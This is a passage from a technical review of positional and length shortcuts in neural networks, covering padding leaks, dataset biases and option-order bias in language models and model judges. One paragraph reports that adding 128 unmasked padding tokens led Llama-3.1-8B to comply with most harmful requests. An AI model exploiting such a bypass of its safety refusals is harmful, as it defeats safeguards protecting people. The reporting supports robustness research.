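In another experiment, the matching item was always first or last in training. Two-layer networks with sine-wave or rotary encoding learned to favour both ends, while those with only a causal mask learned to favour the first position but not the last. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mask adds a bias towards the beginning rather than imitating a position encoding. That is too strong as a general claim, because Nanda's model also had no encoding and learned to find the previous token anywhere in the sequence. The bias is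 compatible with the preference for nearby tokens that Kim and colleagues found, because that preference concerns scores within a layer. The first token can receive low scores in each layer and still gain influence through the tokens in between.

Large language models do not collapse onto the first token, although the theory predicts that they should. Wu and colleagues left this as an open problem. Herasimchyk and colleagues explain it by the residual connections, which the theory leaves out. They give each layer a weight between 0 and 1 that measures how much attention contributes relative to the residual path. If the weights have a finite sum over infinitely many layers, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do, later tokens keep some influence. If every layer has the same positive weight, the first token still takes over as the number of layers grows.

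Real models have a limited number of layers, so the researchers measured the weights in trained models and used them to predict how much each position influences the next token. They compared the predicted and measured influence profiles in 30 combinations of model and dataset, using a distance that is 0 when the two are identical. The average distance was 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.09 for theirs. In most profiles, influence was high at both ends.

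Chowdhury argues for studying untrained models because the effects of architecture and learning cannot be separated in the weights of trained ones. RoPE made almost no difference in untrained models because random vectors are just as random after a rotation. This reasoning no longer applies once training has shaped the queries and keys. *LLM Biases* (2026) shows that RoPE can then favour some positions without consistently favouring the earliest or the latest. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) argues that the distances at which useful information occurs in the training data determine which rotation frequencies a model relies on.

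In experiments by Wu and colleagues, accuracy was high at both ends of the sequence and low in the middle only when the training data had favoured both ends. Architecture gives a model a tendency to favour certain positions, which training data can strengthen, redirect or leave unused. A preference for one option letter in a multiple-choice test, or a retrieval model's preference for the start of a document, may therefore come from the architecture, the training data or both.

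### Padding tokens and attention masks

Computers process texts in batches, and all texts in a batch must have the same length, so software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. Right padding puts these tokens after the text, and left padding puts them before it. Models that generate text need left padding because they continue from the last position. With right padding, that position could hold a padding token instead of the end of the text.

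A second mask, usually called the attention mask, marks real tokens with 1 and filler with 0. The model sets filler's attention scores to minus infinity before softmax, which gives filler a weight of exactly zero. With right padding and a causal mask, real tokens can't attend to filler even without this second mask, because the filler comes after them. In this setup, filler causes a problem only if a later step reads its positions.

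### Four ways padding reveals length

**Pooling over padding.** Many text classifiers average all token vectors before classifying. If zero vectors pad every text to 512 positions and one component equals 1 in every real token, that component averages 100/512, or 0.20, for a 100-token text and 0.78 for a 400-token text. A classifier can infer length from this number regardless of content. The other components shrink by the same factor, so padding changes the average vector's size but not its direction. Dividing by the number of real tokens instead of 512 gives 1 for both texts, which removes the length signal. With maximum pooling, padding affects a component only when it is negative in every real token. The maximum is then 0 if there is any padding, which reveals the presence of padding but not the amount.

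A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a state vector at each step. If it continues through right padding, the state keeps changing after the text ends, so the final state depends on the number of padding tokens. Stopping at the last real token solves this problem. Left padding avoids it only if the padding tokens leave the initial state unchanged.

Without an attention mask, a model treats padding tokens like any others, and their share of the attention weight depends on how many there are. A mask can also hide too much. Some software pads with the end-of-text token, so a mask that hides every copy of that token also hides the one marking the real end of the text.

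**Shifted position indices.** If software numbers positions from the start of a left-padded input, the first word of a short text gets a high number. With an absolute encoding, a model can infer the text's length from this number even when the attention mask is correct. Counting from the first real token prevents this. RoPE is not affected because it uses the distances between tokens, which stay the same when all tokens shift together.

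The table compares texts of 100 and 400 tokens, each padded to 512. The recurrent example assumes that the state starts at 1 when the text ends and loses 1% with each padding token. The missing-mask example assumes equal attention weights.

| Leak | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a component equal to 1 in real tokens | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Recurrent state after right padding | 0.02 | 0.32 |
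| Attention weight on filler without a mask | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Index of the first word after left padding, counting from 0 | 412 | 112 |

### Length cues that remain behind a correct mask

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their answers, have analysed a small transformer that performs the bracket task from the worked example. It has three layers and no causal mask, and it takes strings of up to 40 brackets. An attention mask hides the filler after shorter strings, so the network cannot read the filler to apply the padding rule.

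The network is right 99.99% of the time on random strings. The analysis attributes its decisions to the proportion of opening brackets, computed from the right-hand end, and to whether the string begins with an opening bracket, neither of which depends on length. The main parts of this explanation recovered 88% to 93% of the network's performance, so other factors may also influence its decisions.

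The network can still infer a string's length when the padding is masked. Each string has a start token and an end token. With equal attention weights, the start token has a weight of 1/12 for a string of 10 brackets and 1/22 for a string of 20. The position of the end token also gives the length directly. If length had predicted the label, as it does in the worked example, this network could have learned to classify by length even with its padding correctly masked. The same is true of a text classifier that averages only over real tokens, because the average of their position vectors changes with the length of the text. Masking prevents accidental leaks through padding, but removing the correlation between length and label requires changing the data.

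### What unmasked padding does to language models

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when masking fails in ten language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They put up to 128 padding tokens in front of prompts and set the attention mask to treat the padding as real input. This can also happen by accident when a programmer omits the mask in a widely used software library.

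Answer quality fell sharply from four padding tokens onwards in both Llama 2 models and Qwen-1.8B. When asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B answered normally with four padding tokens, gave an empty answer with eight, and produced a string of fragments and digits with 16. The Gemma models hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused harmful requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens but complied with 77.5% of them at 128. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, as padding increased, its bias fell in some categories and rose in others.

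These results show that the models are fragile, but not that they learned a shortcut. The models were trained with masked padding, so they had no opportunity to associate the amount of filler with any answer. Putting filler in front of a prompt also moves the text and changes the first token, so the experiment changes several things at once. Ruscio and colleagues found two attention heads in Qwen-2.5-3B whose main output depended almost entirely on which token was first. It is unknown whether this dependence explains the failures.

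Models trained with unmasked padding can learn to use it. *Padding Tone* (2025) examined six text-to-image models that do not mask the padding in their prompts. In some, padding tokens carried information about the prompt that affected the image, and appeared to serve as extra storage. A shorter prompt leaves more of these tokens, so the amount of padding is part of the input to such a model.

### Procedures tied to training lengths

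A model can also learn the lengths in its training data as part of a task. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained one-layer transformers to copy, flip or reverse random strings of the letters a and b, where flipping changes each a to b and each b to a. Each training set had 28,000 examples, with strings of either 21 to 30 or 31 to 40 letters.

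The models were perfect or nearly perfect on new strings of the training lengths but failed almost every time on longer ones. For copying and flipping, however, the output on longer strings was usually correct until it stopped too early. The models had learned the operation, but also a positional shortcut of stopping at a length limit that was not part of the task.

Shorter strings were easier than longer ones. Models trained only on copying or only on flipping usually handled them, although this ability mostly appeared after performance at the training lengths had stopped improving. Models trained to reverse strings did not generalise to shorter or longer strings. They may have been too small, since theoretical work cited in the paper suggests that reversal needs two layers.

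In a second version of the tasks, the model had to write its own padding after the edited string, starting with one c and then adding enough d's to bring the total to 70 letters. The training strings had 31 to 40 letters, so their padding was always 30 to 39 letters long. At test time, a string of 10 letters needed 60 letters of padding, and the longest padding from training, 39 letters, would bring the total to only 49. The model could no longer both reach 70 letters and keep the padding within the range it had learned.

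The models for copying and flipping often edited the short string correctly but stopped the padding too early, at lengths closer to those in training. Sometimes they wrote only 5 to 15 letters of padding, which matched neither regularity. The models had often kept to the total of 70 at first, but these errors became more common as training on the same data continued. Longer training similarly increased the image classifiers' reliance on the white patch.

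Zavoral and colleagues suggest that the models may be able to continue strings correctly past the training lengths. They could have tested this by blocking the tokens that end the string, but did not.

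## Datasets in which position or length predicts the label

A position-only baseline is a predictor that sees position or length but no content. If the best such predictor beats chance on a dataset, the dataset offers a positional shortcut. Its accuracy is

Σₚ P(p) · max_y P(y | p).

P(p) is the share of examples at position p, and P(y | p) is the share of those examples with label y. The best content-blind rule gives every position its most common label. Suppose a network must decide whether a marked sentence states the main point of a document, and the dataset holds 100 such sentences:

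| Place of the sentence | Main point | Not the main point | Correct under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Middle | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| End | 5 | 15 | 15 |

The baseline scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.70, or 70%. Always answering "main point" scores 60% without using position, so position adds ten percentage points here. Comparing the baseline with a coin toss, which scores 50%, would overstate the gain as twenty points.

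A baseline that predicts the label from position alone can miss a correlation. If 90% of the sentences at the beginning and 60% of those at the end state the main point, the best guess is the same in both places. Position then adds nothing to the baseline's accuracy, but a network could still combine it with weak evidence from the content. The baseline can also exaggerate a correlation. If every example has a unique position, the baseline scores 100% on the examples used to fit it, so researchers should test it on new ones.

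In some tasks the answer is a location, such as a span of text or a segment of video. The blind rule, which ignores the input's content, then predicts the most common location.

### Length as a class cue

In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) describe trying to warn insurance analysts early about very costly claims, whose files differed in length from those on ordinary claims. They consider most public datasets free of this problem, so they introduced it into four of them. For example, they kept only negative Yelp reviews longer than 127 tokens and positive ones shorter than that, so that length alone predicts the label perfectly.

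RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, scored 100% on all four matched tests when trained on the altered sets. On the reversed tests, it scored 0% on three datasets and 13.3% on the fourth, which has three labels instead of two. The same model trained on the unaltered data scored between 82% and 98% on both kinds of test.

Length rarely separates real classes this cleanly, so the researchers also varied the overlap between the two length distributions. For two equally common classes whose distributions overlap by a fraction o, the baseline formula reduces to 1 − o/2. The table compares this value with the researchers' accuracies on Amazon reviews, in per cent.

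| Overlap in training | Length alone, at best | Matched test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 (original) | 54 | 95 | 94 |
| 80 | 60 | 97 | 77 |
| 50 | 75 | 98 | 38 |
| 25 | 88 | 99 | 15 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The model lost 17 points on the reversed test, even though length alone is a poor predictor at 80% overlap and the content is enough for 95% accuracy. A cue that is weak on average can predict the label perfectly for some examples. In this training set, every review above 200 tokens was negative and every review below 40 was positive. The matched score rose by two points, so a developer who saw only that score would have thought the skewed data had improved the model.

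Baillargeon and Lamontagne also trained one part of RoBERTa at a time. Training only the final classification layer gave 98% on the matched test and 51% on the reversed one. That layer receives only the output of the pretrained network, which must therefore already contain information about length. Training only the embeddings gave about 55% on every test. The researchers were surprised that the embeddings, which include position, had not learned length, but a model that scores 55% has learned hardly anything about the content either. Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

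### Answers in the first sentence

SQuAD is a collection of questions about short passages. Models answer by marking where the answer starts and ends in the passage. The first sentence contains the answer for 28,263 of the 87,599 training questions and for 34% of the development questions, which researchers use for testing. A model that always chose the first sentence would find the right sentence about a third of the time, but would still need to locate the answer within it.

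In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained models on only those 28,263 questions. They measured F1, which scores the word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one. BERT, a pretrained transformer, scored 37.5% overall, with 85.8% on questions whose answer was in the first sentence and 12.1% on the rest. XLNet, which uses relative position encodings, scored 45.3% overall, and BiDAF, an older recurrent model, scored 27.9%. When BERT was trained instead on the same number of randomly drawn questions, it scored 85.1%.

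Cutting every training passage down to its first sentence raised BERT's F1 to 81.2%, even though the answers' positions did not change. This is probably because a preference for the first sentence doesn't help the model find the answer when the passage has only one sentence, so training no longer reinforces it. Shuffling the sentences instead raised F1 to a similar 81.9%.

Ko and colleagues also developed a correction that leaves the passages intact. During training, they combine the model's probability p for each word with a fixed preference b, based on where the training answers occur:

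p̂ = softmax(log p + g · log b).

Training adjusts the model so that p̂ is correct, while testing uses p alone. Because b already favours the first sentence, learning that preference in the model does less to improve p̂. With g fixed at 1, F1 rose only to 42.2%. When the network learned g for each example, g averaged 7.42 and F1 reached 81.6%.

The definition of b explains much of this difference. The researchers set log b to 1 for words in the first sentence and to 0 for all others. When g is 1, this raises the probability of a first-sentence word relative to any other word by a factor of only e, or about 2.7, which is far too little for a training set in which every answer is in the first sentence. When g is 7.42, the factor is about 1,700.

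BERT trained on all of the original SQuAD scored 88.7% on first-sentence answers and 88.6% on the others, so it learned no measurable positional shortcut even though a third of the answers were in the first sentence. Training only on first-sentence answers did produce a shortcut on other datasets. Compared with training on the full set, it lowered BERT's F1 from 69.9% to 28.0% on NewsQA and from 78.8% to 56.8% on Natural Questions, although some of the loss came from having less training data. The correction raised F1 to 44.5% on NewsQA and 72.8% on Natural Questions.

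### Where the relevant passage sits in a document

A dense retriever turns questions and documents into vectors and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the question's. Such retrievers do worse when the relevant passage comes late in a document. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) test whether the training data cause this. News articles put the main facts first, and in MS MARCO, a common training set of search questions, relevant passages usually come early.

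This task has no position-only baseline because every document has a beginning, so a rule without access to content cannot choose between documents. Position can still affect training by indicating which part of a document its vector should represent. Yu and colleagues describe position as a feature that separates right documents from wrong ones, but that seems inaccurate for their skewed training sets. The wrong documents in a batch had similar lengths, and each had its own question about the corresponding part.

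The researchers divided Wikipedia articles into thirds and used a language model to write questions answerable from only one third. They kept a question only if three other ranking models all scored the intended third at least 0.3 above each of the other two, which left 481,236 of about 2.9 million questions. From these they drew four training sets of about 40,900 questions each, with the same mix of document lengths. The relevant passage was always at the beginning of the document in one set, in the middle in another, and at the end in a third, while the fourth set spread it evenly across the three positions. They trained eight pretrained models on each set.

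If the bias comes from the data, reversing the correlation should reverse the bias, and spreading answers evenly across positions should flatten it. Both happened in all eight models. The table shows nDCG@10 scores for one model, Qwen3-0.6B, on SQuAD questions grouped by where the answer starts. nDCG@10 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the correct document is nearer the top of the first ten results.

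| Passage position in training | Answer in the first 100 characters | Answer after character 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.672 | 0.407 |
| End | 0.415 | 0.702 |

The researchers measure sensitivity to position with an index, 1 − (lowest score / highest score) over all groups. For the model trained on beginnings, the index is 1 − 0.407/0.672, or about 0.39. With even placement, it fell to 0.07. Across the eight models, even placement lowered the index on these questions by 57% to 87% relative to the worst skewed training set. It also gave the highest average score in five models and came within 0.007 of the highest in the other three.

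These comparisons use different questions at different positions, and the end of an article may contain different kinds of facts. Yu and colleagues therefore kept the question fixed and moved the same passage to the beginning, middle or end of its document. The passage's position accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation in average scores for models trained on one position, and at most 2% for models trained on evenly distributed positions.

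In another check, they trained BERT with its position embeddings set to zero. It learned almost no directional preference from the skewed training sets and could still retrieve documents. A model without position encoding but with a causal mask did acquire the bias, as expected if the mask supplies position information. Architecture also had some effect. In GPT-2-medium, the similarity between question and document stayed highest for passages at the very end of the document, even after training on passages at the beginning.

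Standard benchmarks can fail to reveal this bias, and can even give biased models higher scores. On three datasets from BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests, models trained with the relevant text at the beginning of passages averaged 0.393, while models trained with it spread evenly averaged 0.345. The gap was largest on FEVER, where most of the relevant passages come early, and it reversed on SciFact, where they are more spread out. The balanced training sets are public, but their questions are synthetic, and balancing has not been tested in large production systems.

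### Anomalies at the end of a recording

Time-series anomaly detection looks for unusual stretches in a sequence of measurements, such as spacecraft telemetry. Wu and Keogh (2020) found in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* that many anomalies in test data from Yahoo and NASA lie near the end of the series. They call this run-to-failure bias, because many machines run until they break and the recording stops there. They write that a rule that labels the last point as anomalous "has an excellent chance of being correct", but they give no score for it. If one anomalous point were equally likely to be anywhere in a series of 1,000 points, the rule would be right in about one of every 1,000 series.

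Wu and Keogh do not show that any trained detector used this cue. A detector trained only on normal data never sees where anomalies occur, so it cannot learn the correlation. The bias then distorts comparisons between methods, since a useless rule scores far above what readers take for chance. This bias is one of four flaws they describe. Another is that many series are too easy. With settings tuned to each series, one line of code comparing neighbouring values solved 316 of the 367 Yahoo series.

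They urged researchers to abandon the old datasets and published a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, with one anomaly in each test series. They made some of these anomalies themselves and put them in random places. In a recording of a person's right footsteps, for example, they replaced one randomly chosen step with a step from the weaker left foot.

*PaAno* (2026) still lists anomalies restricted to the end of a series among the flaws of commonly used benchmarks, and evaluates its own method on TSB-AD, a newer, corrected collection. A survey, *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024), objects that having normal data before anomalies may be intrinsic to the task, since systems more often run normally and then fail than the reverse. That is a fair point about order, but it does not justify using the end of the file, because a detector monitoring a running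 machine has no information about which measurement will be the last.

### Finding a described moment in a video

In moment retrieval, a model receives a video and a sentence and must give the start and end times of the event described. A prediction usually counts as correct if its overlap with the annotated moment is more than half of the total time the two cover. Predicting the entire video therefore counts as correct whenever the moment lasts more than half of the video.

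Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020) examined two standard datasets in *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*. For Charades-STA, paid workers filmed themselves acting out short scripts. Its moments tend to start at the beginning of the video and last about a fifth of its length. The verb in the query is a further clue, since "open" usually occurs at the start and "leave" often at the end. For ActivityNet Captions, annotators wrote a paragraph about a whole YouTube video and then marked the time of each sentence. Many of its moments start at the beginning and last about a tenth of the video.

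Random start and end times scored 10.8% on Charades-STA and 13.6% on ActivityNet Captions. The researchers compared this with three methods that don't use the video. The first predicts the typical times in the training set, and the second predicts the typical times for the first verb in the sentence. The third is a version of a published network, 2D-TAN, that receives the full sentence but replaces the video input with a learned map that is the same for every video. On Charades-STA, the verb method outperformed several published models that use the video. On ActivityNet Captions, the modified 2D-TAN came close to the best published score.

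To find out whether the better models used the video, Otani and colleagues cut each test video into short segments and shuffled them. 2D-TAN's scores hardly changed on either dataset, and 67.9% of its predictions for ActivityNet Captions stayed exactly the same. SCDM, another leading model, got much worse on Charades-STA but not on ActivityNet Captions, so how much an architecture relies on the order of the video can depend on the dataset.

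Individual annotators scored 42.8% on Charades-STA, below SCDM's 51.7%, partly because they had not learned the typical times. The official annotations were also unreliable, because some sentences fit several moments in a video. When the researchers collected five new annotations per sentence and accepted a match with any of them, people scored 83.3%, SCDM 59.5% and the verb rule 36.5%.

Other researchers have since repaired the datasets by splitting them differently. *A Closer Look at Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (2021) introduced Charades-CD and ActivityNet-CD, each with an additional test set in which moments occur at different times than in training. A longer paper, *A Closer Look at Debiased Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos* (2022), adds that scores are unreliable on such data when the required overlap is low. If the required overlap is 0.3, predicting the whole video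 counts as correct for every moment that covers more than 30% of it.

The new splits made the bias measurable, but models still have it. *Towards Debiasing Temporal Sentence Grounding in Video* (2021) reports two corrections that improved accuracy on the shifted tests, but the predicted times on ActivityNet-CD still resembled those in the training set. *Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding* (2025) varies when moments occur in training. This raised the Moment-DETR model's score from 46.7% to 54.9% on the shifted Charades-CD test and from 24.4% to 30.2% on the shifted ActivityNet-CD test.

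### Silence before and after speech

The ASVspoof competitions provide data for training detectors of fake speech. In the 2019 data for synthetic and converted voices, real recordings have much longer silences at the beginning and end than many of the fakes. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to developers of speech synthesis software, who usually trim silence from their training recordings, so the software's output starts and ends abruptly.

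The usual measure is the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where a detector wrongly accepts the same share of fakes as it wrongly rejects of real recordings. Guessing gives 50%, and lower is better. A small network that received one number, the length of the opening silence, reached 15.1%. The researchers then trained three larger detectors on the audio itself, with and without the silence at both ends:

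| Detector | Error with silence | Error with silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 8.3% | 27.3% |

Without the silence, all three models did worse than the network that was given only the length of the silence. When Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM on untrimmed audio and trimmed only the test recordings, its error rose from 7.4% to 35.3%.

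Trimming silence from real recordings also removes faint room and microphone noise, which synthesis software may imitate badly and which the researchers regard as a legitimate clue. The increases in error therefore reflect the loss of both the duration shortcut and some intended signal. The single-number network shows that duration alone is informative, but not how much of the larger detectors' accuracy depended on it.

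Whether fakes contain more or less silence than real recordings varies with how the fakes were made. In the 2019 competition's task on replayed recordings, *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) found that the fakes had more silence at the end than the real recordings did. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) found that the share of silence differed markedly between real speech and the output of most text-to-speech systems in the 2019 training and development data, but that in another dataset the output of one synthesiser, Tacotron2, contained about as much silence as real speech.

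The next edition of the competition did not remove the problem. The network that used only silence length scored 19.9% and 17.4% on the two 2021 tasks for which Müller and colleagues submitted it. The 2021 evaluation did include hidden subsets without non-speech intervals, and the top systems did worse on them, according to the review in Elabid and Arar (2026), *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*

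Researchers still use the 2019 data. Elabid and Arar trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech model. They gave WavLM recordings without padding because padding altered its features even with an attention mask. When they trimmed only the test audio, the error rose by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. They also cite an analysis of two other speech models in which silence explained 13% to 14% of the difference between real and fake speech on the 2019 evaluation data, but less than 1% on publicly available recordings of public figures. A detector that depends on silence in the competition data would have little of that cue to use on the public-figure recordings.

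### How these correlations arise

Some of the correlations come from recording habits. Engineers stop recording when a machine fails, and people acting out a script open a door before they leave through it. Recording habits also explain the correlations in robot benchmarks that keep objects in fixed places. Because the labels are correct, relabeling cannot remove these correlations, but changing the recordings can. Otani and colleagues suggest cutting videos short or joining several together so that events occur at more varied times.

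Biases that come from annotation habits are easier to correct after the data has been collected. The ActivityNet annotators described whole videos and then marked when each sentence applied, while people who write multiple-choice tests may put the right answer under some letters more often than others. If the material is varied enough, researchers can select or split the examples differently, as they did with the video datasets and the retrieval questions.

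The silence cue arose because the two classes were preprocessed differently. Trimming every recording by the same rule does not guarantee equal silence in both classes. Elabid and Arar measured silence that remained after trimming at the usual threshold, and they warn that stricter thresholds may also remove quiet speech.

The insurance files have a different cause, since a costly claim may itself generate more paperwork. If so, length is a real consequence of the claim's cost, and a program that sorts closed files could reasonably use it. But an early warning has to come while the file is still short. If the model was trained on complete files, the length cue will be missing when it makes its prediction, just as a machine that is still running has no last measurement.

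## Language models that answer by the order of the options

In a multiple-choice test, the first option is usually labelled A, so an option's letter usually matches its position. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as chance would predict. D was also the last option, and a single ordering cannot show whether the system favoured the letter or the position. The system could have learned this preference from training data in which D was usually right, and only in that case would it be a positional shortcut.

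### Letter, place or learned rule

Suppose a model answers A far too often. Researchers can look for the cause by reordering, relabelling or retraining. Reordering moves the contents of the options while the letters stay in place. Relabelling keeps the contents in place and changes the letters, for instance so that they run D, C, B, A from top to bottom. Retraining means training the same starting model twice, once on questions whose right answer is usually A and once on questions with evenly spread answers. Each cause predicts a different set of results:

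| Cause | Reorder | Relabel | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for the letter A | Still answers A | Picks the last option | Preference appears in both versions |
| Preference for the first place | Still answers A | Picks the first option, now D | Preference appears in both versions |
| Learned rule that A is correct | Still answers A | Depends on whether the rule concerns the letter or the place | Preference appears only after skewed training |

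Reordering therefore shows only that something other than content influences the answer. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), researchers asked the small model Phi-3-mini which type of energy a radiator gives off and rotated the four options. It answered A every time, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three orders, "heat" still received 32% to 44% of the probability, so the content influenced the model, but not enough to overcome its bias toward A. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoided D when the right answer was moved there, and notes that this method cannot separate the effect of the letter from that of the position.

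Retraining takes more compute than the other two tests, but only retraining can show whether a preference came from the training data. *Maya a1* (2026) raises the question of whether a decision model's sensitivity to order is learned from the order of the training options or built into the way the model handles position. The paper's training recipe keeps options in their listed order unless the user turns on shuffling, so a model could learn to prefer certain positions.

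### Early findings on option order

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how much accuracy could change if someone who knew the right answers chose the order of the options. GPT-4 scored 57% on abstract algebra with the original order, 80% with the most favourable orders and 27% with the least favourable. For the older InstructGPT, the gap between the best and worst scores reached 74 points on a test of logical deduction.

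An ordinary user would not see such swings, because nobody arranges the options question by question to help or harm the model. The gap can also be large even if the model has no consistent preference for a position, because small changes can alter its answer when it is undecided. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka proposed that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. In support, they found that the gap was larger on tests where the models made more errors. For over 94% of the questions on which order changed their answer, the models also answered that more than one option could well be right. That figure means little without the rate for questions on which order did not change their answer.

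Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the options in their original order, 68.2% when the right answer was always at A and 41.2% when it was always at D. GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest when the right answer was always at C.

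The researchers measured the bias by calculating, for each letter, how often the model was right when that letter was correct, and taking the standard deviation of these rates. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option or the last, but fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and asked the model to write out its choice. They concluded that the main cause was a preference for particular letters, which they call token bias. An option's position had an irregular effect, and Llama-30B kept a pronounced bias even without letters.

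Models from the same family, trained on the same data, favoured different letters. Zheng and colleagues took this as evidence against the explanation that the models had learned their preferences from training data in which some letters were correct more often than others.

When the options had letters, Zheng and colleagues took an open model's answer to be the letter with the highest probability as the first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) tested whether models' written answers are equally sensitive to order. As *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises the result, the written answers were more robust where the two methods gave different answers.

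### Option order in recent models

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng et al., 2026) tested six recent language models on 1,700 hard questions, with each question's options shown in eight different orders. The models, which included GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all used little or no extended reasoning. Each option kept its letter when it moved, so a model that favored the letter A would have chosen the same content every time. Any change of answer therefore came from the new order or from chance.

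Accuracy varied by at most 2.6 percentage points across the eight orders for each of the six models, but individual answers changed much more. When the researchers reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol changed 56 answers from right to wrong, 62 from wrong to right and 52 from one wrong option to another, for a net gain of six correct answers. It stayed right across all eight orders on 88.9% of the questions it had answered correctly at first, compared with 52.0% for GLM-5.3-Flash.

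Most of this instability did not come from the order of the options. Song and colleagues also asked each question eight times in the original order, and GLM-5.3-Flash still lost 42.1% of its initial successes. Across the six models, reordering raised the share of questions with a changed answer by only 2 to 7 percentage points. It raised that share by about 26 points for Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to the options directly instead of writing an answer. Twelve open imitations of Jev lost at most 1.3% of their initial successes when the order stayed fixed and between 23% and 64% when it changed. Repeating the questions without reordering the options would have missed nearly all of this instability.

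*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured which answer positions language models favour on a Ukrainian exam for judges. It hid the questions and put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45% of the time and the first 8%. It was right on 65% of items when the answer was last and 12% when it was first. GPT-5.6 chose all four positions about equally often. On a larger set of items from the same exam, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered A 92% of the time. All of these models answered without seeing the question, so the figures show their default choices rather than how they behave when they know the answer.

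Ovcharov then replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits. Sonnet 4.6 still chose the first option 9% to 10% of the time, while its rate for the last option varied between 31% and 48%. He concludes that the bias depends mainly on an option's position and less on its label. Zheng and colleagues had also replaced the letters with digits and found a bias of similar size, but they took this as evidence of a preference for certain labels.

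The same kind of result cannot support both conclusions. In both experiments the new labels still ran in their usual order, so the first label stayed in the first position. A model that favoured the last position would therefore give the same result as one that favoured the last label of any familiar series. Shuffling the labels, as Zheng and colleagues also did, is the better test because it separates label from position. Their models were three years older, so the main cause may also have changed.

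When a recent model has the full question, its preference for options in a particular position can be small. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) shuffled five options independently for each of 29,580 decisions about escalation by a Claude model. The model chose the first option 22.1% of the time and each of the others between 18.8% and 20.0%, compared with 20% for an even spread. The difference is statistically clear with so many decisions, but it would rarely change a conclusion.

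*Bits or permutations?* also describes a study in which Tamba (2026) tested four commercial models on every order of the answers. Tamba could detect position bias only where a model was right on about 60% to 95% of questions. Above 95%, too few answers could be changed by position, which fits Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's proposal about uncertainty. The lower limit seems less general, since Sonnet 4.6 showed its strong preference for the last option while scoring about 34% with the questions removed.

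### Models that judge pairs of answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge that reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. Position bias in the judge can determine which product wins a comparison. The standard check is to run the comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the judge picks the first answer both times, it has picked a different text each time, so its choices are inconsistent.

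Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges this way on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human ratings. They report how far the first answer's share of wins departs from one half:

| Judge | Position bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

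Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Its verdicts were also among the most reproducible on repeated comparisons, with a reliability of 0.992. High reproducibility does not rule out position bias, because a judge that always chose the first answer would also be perfectly reproducible.

A judge's average bias can be near zero even if it often contradicts itself. If it picks the first answer in both orders for 20 pairs and the second in both orders for another 20, the errors cancel. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often a verdict changed after a swap. The median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Extended reasoning was turned off in models that offer it, so the results may not hold with it on.

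The direction of the bias depends on the task as well as the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which compares summaries, it favoured the second. It chose whichever summary came second in 273 of the 329 pairs where the order affected its verdict, and whichever came first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second summary even more strongly, by 794 pairs to one, although its bias on MT-Bench was only 0.041. A judge that passes a swap test on one kind of text may therefore fail it on another.

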